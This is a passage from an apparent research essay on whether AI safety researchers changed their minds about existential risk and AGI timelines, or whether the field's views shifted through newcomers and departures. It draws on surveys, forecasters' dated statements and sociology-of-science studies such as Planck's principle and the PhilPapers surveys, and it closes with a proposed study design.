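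This result doesn't show how far people moved, since someone who went from 50% to 45% counts the same as someone who went from 50% to 5%. Clarke and his colleagues also pointed out that respondents may not have rejected any part of the *Superintelligence* argument, but just come to think that some other disaster was likely to happen first. The main part of the survey asked people to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% between the possible scenarios. Someone who answered in the same way would report a fall if they had just learned about more dangers. For example, if their estimate of the total risk rose from 10% to 20% while they still gave the hostile AI a 5% chance, its share would drop from half to a quarter.

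As in the EA surveys, faulty memories and the absence of people who had left the field could also have affected the result. By 2020 the field had been discussing its move away from the *Superintelligence* picture for several years, and respondents may have remembered their own views as changing in the same way. Many of those who had left had probably lowered their estimates too.

People in the field also disagreed widely. The median share for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but at least one person gave each scenario 70% or more. With views that far apart, the average depends a good deal on who answers.

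### Whether familiarity leads to concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that AI experts who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned, and suggested that some scepticism came from unfamiliarity more than disagreement. If learning about AI safety makes people more worried, spreading its ideas should change people's minds.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. About ten were safety researchers, so the survey can't show much about safety researchers as a group. Field also asked for years of experience in machine learning rather than in safety. Respondents rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), rather than giving a probability of catastrophe.

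They also rated how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The better people knew it, the less they agreed that the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Knowing the term was almost unrelated to agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (0.09).

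The few safety researchers could have produced most of the −0.23 correlation. Their nine average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. They averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. The reported statistics imply a sample of about 80. If the safety researchers also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did on a five-point scale, the correlation would be roughly −0.17 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the others. The result could then mainly reflect that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI.

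Even a strong correlation between familiarity with AI safety and concern about AI wouldn't show that reading about safety persuades people, because those who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried about AI before they read anything. If 12 of them and 12 of the other 80 then read the safety literature, and nobody changes their mind, half the readers will be worried, compared with about 11% of the non-readers. The result would look the same if about 11% of the researchers had been worried at first, a random 24 had read the literature, and it had convinced nine or ten of them.

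The economist Philip Trammell has described how such self-selection can build up over several rounds. People who find the first few arguments unconvincing stop reading, so most of those who come to know the subject well have been convinced at every stage. One commenter replied that if the claim being argued for were false, the most dedicated readers would eventually come across the weaker arguments and the objections, and stop believing it. That could limit the effect, but only if they keep reading after they are convinced and can find the objections as easily as the arguments.

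A better test is to assign readings at random, as Field did on a small scale. Each participant responded to the same statements before and after reading a short passage. Three passages warned about dangerous technology and were by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Average concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

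Field took this as a sign that people hold robust worldviews that they find hard to update. The test was too small to show that, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If people's ratings typically change by around 0.7 of a point between rounds for unrelated reasons, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of 0.6 of a point or more. That is about a third of the gap between the safety researchers and everyone else on whether the risks are overstated, so the test could have missed a fairly large effect.

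Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, while people who know these ideas well have usually spent months or years with them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the same fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship could have attracted people who were already worried, persuaded others once they arrived, or both. To find out, someone would have had to ask the fellows the same questions before they applied and again when they left.

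## Dated public statements and people's recollections

Many of today's AI safety researchers posted their views ten years ago on blogs and forums that show the author and date. Nobody surveyed most of them at the time, but a researcher can use these posts to build something like a panel survey, which tracks the same people's views over time. The usual alternative is to ask longtime researchers what they used to believe, which people are bad at remembering.

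### Rebuilding a panel from the record

The researcher first picks a question and a starting date, then lists everyone who stated a position around that date. The list has to come only from records from that time, because a list of people who are well known today would leave out anyone who lost interest. The researcher then looks for each person's later statements at fixed intervals and codes them by a rule written in advance.

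For forecasts, the rule has to specify which event counts and which statistic to use. Newspapers mixed up two statistics when they covered the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that several articles compared its old *most likely* year with its new *median*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median for AGI about two and a half years later. Measured from the old most likely year of 2027, the delay looks a year longer.

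The rule also has to define what counts as a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Just after ChatGPT came out, he tweeted that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant read the tweet as a median forecast of late 2028. Yudkowsky held that nobody knew the date, though he thought other people's timelines were too long. Coders might therefore disagree about whether to enter 2028 or leave the date blank.

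Two people should therefore code the statements separately. Their raw agreement can be misleading, so the standard check, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both coders mark 70% of people as unchanged, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of 0.64, which is decent but leaves many doubtful cases.

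When someone makes no later statement about a view, that has to count as missing data. Suppose 100 people expected a sudden leap in AI in 2016, only 40 of them said anything about it later, and 24 of those 40 had dropped the idea. Treating the other 60 as still in agreement puts the share who changed their minds at 24%, and ignoring them puts it at 60%. From the statements alone, the share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 60 changed their minds, to 84%, if all of them did.

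### Sorting forum authors into old and new

The archives of LessWrong and the EA Forum show who wrote each post, when they wrote it and when they opened their account. An analyst could count everyone who had written about AI before a chosen date as an existing author, code the position each person took in each period, and use the identity to separate conversion from entry and exit. That would test Daniel Filan's impression that the arguments had shifted mostly because different people were writing.

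The analyst should count each author once. If ten longtime authors write six posts each in support of a view, and forty newcomers write one post each against it, 60% of the posts support the view even though only 20% of the authors hold it.

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected alignment papers and forum posts, used software to group them into subfields, identified the prominent researchers in each, and released the dataset. Grouping texts by topic doesn't show what their authors believed, since a post about sudden takeoff may argue for it or against it. To use the dataset to track changes of opinion, someone would still have to code each author's views and follow the authors over time.

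An account's age is only a rough guide to when someone joined the community, because many people read for years before they post. Some people stop posting when they take a job at an AI company, so they seem to have left the field when they haven't. The archive can also list the wrong author or date for a post, because forum staff sometimes repost essays from elsewhere.

### Karnofsky, Hinton and Bengio

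Holden Karnofsky left an unusually good record of changing his mind. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections to the organisation now called MIRI, including that future AI might work as a "tool" that people consult rather than an "agent" that pursues goals. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described his move from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk.

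A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives Karnofsky's reasons. He had accepted much of the basic argument as early as 2007. He saw that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, so he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state.

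Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the subject, without concrete reasons to dismiss it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, the book attracted a lot of praise, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed there was a real problem, and none of the criticisms Karnofsky saw convinced him. A conference in early 2015 strengthened his new view. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which made him think agents might be easier to build than tools.

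Karnofsky checked his memory against documents. He picked out a 2011 text as the best statement of his early position and noted that his few earlier public remarks were vaguer but consistent with it. He also quoted himself from June 2014, when he was partway through the change and guessed that AI risk was neglected for no good reason. These checks make his account much more reliable than an ordinary recollection. But the account doesn't include a probability of catastrophe for any date, so a coder could record the direction of the change but not its size.

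Karnofsky's change of mind also influenced who joined the field. He called it a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on AI risk, and grants pay for new staff. When one person at a funder changes their mind, the new people hired as a result can therefore greatly change the field's overall mix of views.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, publicly changed their positions in 2023. Hinton had told Raffi Khatchadourian, for a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*, that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His new guess was 5 to 20 years. One reason he gave was that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can share what each learns.

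Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades. He pointed to the unexpected abilities of recent systems. The testimony includes both positions, but the earlier one is his recollection in 2023. To include Bengio in a rebuilt panel, a coder would need a statement about timing that he made before he changed his mind.

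Neither man had been part of the AI safety community, so a study of that community would count them only as entrants.

### Cotra's revisions

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report forecasting when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her median was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 more than doubled, from 15% to 35%, while her probability by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%.

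Cotra's main reasons for expecting transformative AI ten years sooner than she had in 2020 included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Anyone classifying her statement should record these separately, because lowering the bar could bring the date forward even if she expected the same progress. She also said that her 2020 numbers had "bounced around quite a lot" and that she would have given meaningfully different ones on other days. A ten-year change with stated reasons is still good evidence that she changed her mind, but a change of two or three years might not be.

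Cotra later joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, including their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 her median forecast was that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

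In January, she put the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after the new results she again thought 10% was about right. A study that recorded only this number would have shown no change, even though her forecast for software tasks had more than quadrupled.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have published a history of their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians earlier by about a year and a half, and the last row below shows the resulting approximate dates.

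| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

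The earliest entries are partly guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. He and Lifland converted these into medians of "maybe" 2070 and 2050. If we assume instead that the chance is the same every year, the medians are about 2061 and 2047, which are 14 years apart rather than 20. The next change, to 2030, is based on a remark about a "point of no return", which doesn't have to arrive at the same time as AGI.

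People's memories of their reasons are also incomplete. Lifland doesn't remember exactly why his median fell to 2038. He has also forgotten why it fell to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because he thought the AI safety community tended to select for short timelines.

Both men then moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025. Kokotajlo was convinced by an argument from Lifland and another colleague, and suspected that a slowdown in one kind of AI training had made him receptive to it. Lifland changed his forecast partly because of corrections to the group's own model. Wiblin (2026) describes a similar shift across the AI world, with short timelines spreading early in 2025 and sentiment reversing in the second half of the year. By April 2026, both forecasters had moved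 their forecasts earlier again because of faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the sharpest revision on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. The update called this the biggest single reason for the new forecasts. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

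Their main forecast was for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this an even chance before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

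That puts Kokotajlo roughly back where he was in January 2024. A panel that questioned him only on those two dates would have shown little change and missed a delay of more than three years and its reversal. Adding a round in January 2026 might not have helped much, because under the test for lasting change, his return to an earlier answer would count as a sign of a settled view. His written reasons suggest that he changed his mind at least twice.

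Others changed their forecasts at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. METR's report gave these people a good reason to update because METR had seen Anthropic's internal data, but the report is still one piece of evidence, no matter how many people reacted to it.

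### Sooner and more dangerous are different claims

Most of these revisions concern when advanced AI will arrive. The probability of a catastrophe also depends on what happens next:

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe if advanced AI arrives by 2100)

Suppose someone's median forecast for advanced AI moves from 2050 to 2035, and their probability that it arrives by 2100 rises from 85% to 95%. If they still think there is a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe, their overall estimate of catastrophe rises only from 17% to 19%. It would rise further if they also thought that an earlier arrival left too little time to make AI safe. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause, but their headline numbers are all about timing.

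By early 2015 Karnofsky had come to think the risk from AI was real, and over the rest of that year he also changed his view of how soon transformative AI would come. Hinton already expected in 2015 that governments would use advanced AI to terrorise people. In 2023 he added the fear that humans would lose control of it, and he also expected it sooner than he had before.

Karnofsky may since have become somewhat less worried. In late 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, a reply that appears to be his lowers the top of that range to perhaps 50%. The reply doesn't mention the bottom of the range or explain the change, and a range of reasonable views isn't the same as his own estimate. If he did become less worried, he did so while many people's timelines were getting shorter.

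Ben Garfinkel's growing doubts about the classic arguments are a clearer example of someone becoming less convinced. But in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel said he was "a bit fuzzy" about what his views had been a few years before, so a coder would need something he wrote in that earlier period. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025, but this doesn't show that they became less convinced, because someone who expects AGI a few years later can still think it just as dangerous.

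### Who leaves a record

These examples involve famous people because they have more reason to explain a change of mind publicly. Karnofsky explained himself because his opinions affected large grants, and newspapers wanted to know why Hinton had left Google. A junior researcher who changes her mind may tell only a few friends. Someone who decides that AI isn't dangerous may find another job and never write about it again, which could be why it is harder to find people who became less worried.

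People are also more likely to write about a change of mind than about still thinking the same thing. Suppose 20 out of 100 people change their minds. If 60% of those 20 publish a later statement, but only 15% of the other 80 do, the record will contain 12 converts and 12 people who stayed put. It will look as if half the group had converted, when only a fifth did. In general,

odds of conversion in the record = true odds × (converts' rate of writing / other people's rate of writing)

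This problem is severe in articles that collect people's updates after a big event, although Mowshowitz's includes a section on the many sceptics. The AI Futures Project's updates are less exposed to it because the group plans to publish them every quarter, whether or not its forecasts have moved much.

Public statements can also differ from private views. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so openly because they feared encouraging others to race to build AI. This is one person's memory of a talk seven years earlier, but if it is accurate, a coder working from public statements would date the speakers' change of mind to whenever they felt free to talk.

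Even without any secrecy, people may publish a view long after they form it. Open Philanthropy's report on how quickly AI might take off came out two months after ChatGPT, but according to someone who worked on it, its basic model and argument had existed since at least December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. Someone who knew only the publication date could easily mistake the report for a reaction to ChatGPT.

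### What veterans remember

When people have left few dated public statements, researchers may have to ask them what they used to think. Gregory Markus tested such recollections in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), using a panel of Americans from the high-school class of 1965 and their parents. In 1982, interviewers asked them for their current positions on several political issues and the positions they had held in 1973. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their 1982 answers than to the answers they had given in 1973.

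Later experiments found the same tendency over much shorter periods. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams had students read a text about whether spanking children works. Students whose beliefs had shifted tended to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been. The EA members who misremembered their satisfaction after the FTX collapse fit this pattern too, because the rating they recalled was close to their current one.

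In a study of AI safety, this bias could make conversion look like a composition effect. Suppose support for some view among long-standing members has fallen from 60% to 30%, and newcomers think the same as they do. If long-standing members' recollections of their own earlier views put past support at 45%, halfway between the two figures, they will report a fall of only 15 points. An analyst who knows from old documents that the group's support fell by 30 points would then attribute the other 15 to newcomers or departures, when the whole fall was due to conversion.

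People who expect to have changed can also overestimate how much they did. Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed this in a 1984 experiment with a study-skills course that did little to improve students' skills. Students who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had said at the time, so the course seemed to have worked. Some of the safety researchers who said in 2020 that they had come to think the *Superintelligence* scenario less likely may have made the same mistake.

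Recollections of what other people believed are no more reliable. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI to take 30 years or more, and asked people to correct him if he was wrong. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord looked up the results of a 2017 exercise in which he and other staff at the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for AGI. Their eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so six of the eight were less than 20 years away.

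Yudkowsky's claim about Open Philanthropy was better supported, since Cotra's 2020 median was 30 years away. But Matthew Barnett pointed out that her forecast was for AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, which is much more demanding than many definitions of AGI. Yudkowsky had remembered the number correctly but attached it to a different event. Participants also disputed whether her report represented the organisation. One said that many of its staff had expected AI sooner, and that most of its AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios where AI arrived sooner.

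Ord's curves are more useful than anybody's memory of that period. If the names are still attached, the curves could serve as the first round of a small panel. Other veterans may have similar material in old emails, slides, bets or grant applications. In February 2024, for example, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because he thought AGI would become 50% likely at about that time. For 2013 to 2017, he remembers only thinking that AGI might well arrive in his lifetime. He and Lifland found no numbers from those years, so they marked his forecast as "Unknown".

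## How other disciplines have separated conversion from replacement

The physicist Max Planck thought that scientists rarely give up a theory they have long defended. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a younger generation grows up with it. People usually shorten this to "science progresses one funeral at a time" and call it Planck's principle.

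Planck in effect predicted that scientific opinion changes mostly because people leave and enter a field, and only a little because people change their minds. Researchers have tested this by dating when individual scientists accepted a theory, examining what happens to a subject after a leading figure dies, and asking the same philosophers the same questions eleven years apart.

### Darwin's contemporaries

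Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond published a study of whether older British scientists took longer than younger ones to accept that species evolve. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, the study tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. The researchers could then date each scientist's acceptance from what he wrote at the time, without relying on anyone's memory. These writings may lag behind the views themselves, as the dated statements of AI researchers may.

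Age made little difference. Most of the scientists had accepted evolution by 1869, and among these, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average, so Hektoen International's summary that age had no influence is slightly too strong. But a gap like that explains very little when few people hold out and scientists' ages vary widely:

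share of variation explained = p × (1 − p) × (age gap)² / (standard deviation of ages)²

If 20% had still not accepted evolution by 1869, the age gap between them and those who had was ten years, and the standard deviation of age was 13 years, then age would explain about 9% of the variation in acceptance.

Comparing older and younger scientists of 1859 leaves out those who trained after the *Origin* came out, the people Planck had most in mind. But most of the existing scientists converted, so newcomers can't have added much to the overall acceptance rate. Suppose 80% of the scientists active since 1859 accepted evolution by 1869, every newcomer did too, and newcomers made up a quarter of the profession. The entry term would be 0.25 × (100 − 80), or only 5 percentage points.

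Studies of other theories have mostly contradicted Planck's claim too. Hektoen International mentions one in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones, possibly because established scientists risk less by backing a theory that most of their colleagues think is absurd. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were also very senior when they publicly changed their positions on AI in 2023, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

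These studies covered theories that were eventually accepted, such as evolution and plate tectonics, both supported by a great deal of evidence. People may convert less readily when the evidence is weaker. Nobody can yet check whether AI will take off suddenly or gradually, so the quick conversion of Darwin's contemporaries is a doubtful guide to how AI safety researchers behave.

To use this method on AI safety, a researcher would need a claim that became prominent at a known time and a list of everyone who was active then, including those who later left. The starting date could be 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The researcher could then record when each person came to expect a gradual takeoff, and compare people by how long they had worked in the field. Years in the field would probably be more informative than age, because a 45-year-old who has just joined has no old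 position to defend.

### After a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested whether the death of a leading scientist changes a field. They thought that even powerful scientists would have a lot to lose by resisting a real revolution, but might have more influence over ordinary research. So they studied the life sciences, which had settled into ordinary research after the major discoveries of molecular biology.

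"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 scientists, from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and 41% of the deaths were sudden. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same subject. Each of the resulting 3,076 collections counted as a subfield, and typically had about 60 papers by the time the scientist died.

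Interest in a subject rises and falls anyway, so Azoulay and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if the star had lived. For each paper led by a star who died, they looked for papers in the same journal and year that were led by a living star. They kept those with a similar number of authors and citations whose star was within five years of the same age. The subfields around these papers, 31,142 in all, served as controls, and each got the date of death of the star it was matched to. The estimate was then

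effect of a death = change in subfields that lost a star − change in matched subfields

Azoulay and colleagues excluded the stars' own papers and divided the rest by whether any author had ever written a paper with the star. Output from former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the controls, while output from everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers would lose about two from collaborators and gain nearly eight from others. The overall rise was about 5%, which could be due to chance.

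Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield. Most of these scientists already had careers in other subjects, so they weren't the new generation Planck described. Their total output didn't rise, so they seem to have shifted work from one subject to another. Their papers drew on newer research and were unusually likely to be highly cited. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%.

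The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the main funding agency's review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most cited stars, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

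### Publishing more and believing something else

Azoulay and colleagues did not ask these scientists what they believed. The collaborators may have published less because they had lost the person who ran the laboratory or won the grants, and may still have agreed with the star. The outsiders may have held the same opinions for years without writing about the subject. Their papers also did not necessarily contradict existing views in the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found indirect evidence that new ideas mostly added to the old ones rather than overturning them.

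Suppose 100 scientists have an opinion on a subject, and 30 of them doubt the star's theory but publish nothing about it while the star is alive. If ten of those doubters start writing papers after the star dies, published opinion will look much more sceptical. An analyst who defines the field as everyone who publishes on the subject will count ten entrants, while one who defines it as everyone with an opinion will count no entrants and no converts.

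The study reveals a link between departures and arrivals that the identity for conversion, entry and exit can't show, because the identity gives them separate terms. If one person's departure encourages ten others to join, the exit term reflects only the views of the person who left, and the effect of the ten who joined appears under entry. A small exit term therefore doesn't mean that a departure was unimportant.

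Using this design on AI safety would require many departures unrelated to the debate. Deaths usually qualify, but resignations often don't, because people may leave an organisation when they stop believing in its work. The researcher would also need to code what each paper argued, since counting papers, as the original study did, doesn't measure belief.

The small number of events would also be a problem. The 8.6% estimate, based on 452 deaths, has a standard error of about three percentage points. With 20 departures and similar data, the standard error would be about 14 points, so even a 25% rise in outsiders' papers could easily be due to chance.

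### The same philosophers eleven years later

Philosophy comes closest to providing the comparison that AI safety lacks. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that repeated the 30 questions asked in a 2009 survey by the same researchers. The 2009 survey covered 931 philosophers in 99 leading departments. The 2020 survey was completed by 648 philosophers in 100 departments chosen by similar criteria. Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who had responded both times. The published percentages are consistent with a matched group of 337 people, or 36% of those who answered in 2009.

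They measured change with a quantity they call swing:

relative strength = percentage who chose an answer − average percentage across the answers offered

swing = relative strength in 2020 − relative strength in 2009

The swing measure adjusts for a change in how many people chose none of the listed answers or more than one, which mattered because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several. In the comparable departments, support for classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%, but support for non-classical logic rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. The swing towards non-classical logic, which is the average of that fall and that rise, was 6.7 points, although the main change was an increase in the "other" category.

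The results for seven positions are below. The last column is the part of each department-level swing that the matched philosophers don't account for.

| Position | Comparable departments | Same people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-classical logic is correct | +6.7 | +4.8 | +1.9 |
| There are objective moral truths | +2.7 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| Don't divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one | +3.1 | +5.9 | −2.8 |
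| Moral judgments needn't motivate the person who makes them | +4.4 | 0 | +4.4 |
| Some knowledge doesn't depend on experience | +4.3 | −1.5 | +5.8 |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | +3.4 | −1.5 | +4.9 |
| Naturalism, which ties philosophy closely to science | −1.7 | +2.8 | −4.5 |

The two comparisons give fairly similar results for logic and moral truth. If the matched group is typical of philosophers who stayed, changes within individuals account for about 70% of the swing towards non-classical logic and none of the swing on whether moral judgments motivate people. On knowledge, aesthetic value and naturalism, the matched philosophers moved in the opposite direction from the departments. The department figures alone would suggest that philosophers had become less sympathetic to naturalism, although those who answered twice had become slightly more sympathetic.

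Bourget and Chalmers also calculated the department swings without anyone who had answered both surveys, and compared them with the swings among those who had answered both. Views that did better in the departments than among those who had answered both were often more popular with younger respondents. Bourget and Chalmers concluded that much, but not all, of the difference came from younger faculty who hadn't taken the 2009 survey.

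That is a reasonable reading, but the last column of the table measures entry and exit only roughly. The matched group included people who had since moved outside the 100 departments, and left out those who had stayed but answered only once. The list of departments had also changed. PhilPeople, the online directory that publishes the results, has a comparison limited to the original departments, which avoids this last problem. Chance alone could also easily produce swings of about two points if a quarter of the 337 respondents gave different answers for no lasting reason, so the −1.5 for knowledge and for aesthetic value may not reflect any real change in views.

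### Do philosophers change their minds?

Most of the swings among the matched philosophers were under two points. Bourget and Chalmers say this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views.

A small net swing is weak evidence that few people changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Among people who answered both rounds, the share of theists went from 10.1% to 10.7%, or from 34 people to 36, which could reflect two changed answers or dozens. Bourget and Chalmers could settle this by publishing how many people gave each pair of answers, though with only two rounds, some of the switching could still be random error.

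Ignoring direction, the average swing across the 67 answers compared was about 2.1 points both among the matched philosophers and in the departments. Most questions therefore had little change for either conversion or replacement to explain, so the small swings also don't show that replacement mattered more.

Even the largest swing in the matched group, 5.9 points against diverting the trolley, may not reflect a change of mind. The 2020 survey had added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people. Philosophers who saw this question first and said they wouldn't push were more likely to say they wouldn't divert the trolley either. Among everyone who took a side on the trolley, about 22% refused to divert it if they had seen the footbridge question first, compared with about 11% if they hadn't.

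If half of the matched group saw the new footbridge question first, it would have raised the share who refused by about six points. Among the matched philosophers who took a side, that share rose by six points, from about 8% to 14%, so the footbridge question could explain the whole change. Researchers could test this by comparing the 2009 answers with only the 2020 answers from people who saw the trolley question first.

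A similar study of AI safety would need an early survey with well-defined questions, a record of the respondents' names, and a way to choose comparable organisations in both years. Choosing comparable departments was fairly easy in philosophy because rankings of established departments already existed, but many of today's AI safety organisations didn't exist eleven years ago. The survey rounds would also have to be much closer together, since AI forecasts such as Daniel Kokotajlo's can shift and shift back within three years.

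### Replacement without funerals

Planck's mechanism is slow because it depends on people dying or retiring. In a profession of constant size with careers of 35 years, about 3% of members leave each year. If everyone held a view at first and no newcomer did, support for it would take about 17 years to halve.

AI safety has recently grown by roughly 25% a year. At that rate, if no newcomers held a particular view, the share of the field holding it would halve in just over three years, even if nobody left or changed their mind. A researcher who looked for replacement by counting retirements would miss this, because the entire fall would have come from newcomers.

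The people who hold the old view also stay in the field. AI safety researchers whose view has become a minority one can still hire, mentor and argue with newcomers, so this kind of change is easier to reverse than one that happens because older physicists die.

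## Designing a study that could answer the question for AI safety

A study of whether AI safety researchers have changed their minds should have two parts. The first would compare the people who were in the field in August 2020 with those who are in it now. The second would follow current members, questioning them at least three times, about a year apart. The first part could produce results within months but would depend partly on memory, while the second would be slower and more reliable.

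August 2020 is a good starting date because Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that month, so 75 researchers' answers to known questions already exist.

### Who counts as a member

The organisers should fix the membership rule before they see anyone's opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, required either at least two years of professional work on AI risk or at least three substantive works on it. All but three of the experts met the first criterion. The new study should not set a two-year minimum, because that would exclude the newest members.

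A better rule would count someone as a member on a given date if, in the previous twelve months, they had held at least a half-time job in AI safety, taken part in a listed fellowship or written two works on listed topics. The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but the same rule has to apply to both dates. The organisers should also record when each person first met each condition, so that anyone who prefers a narrower definition, such as paid staff only, can recalculate the results.

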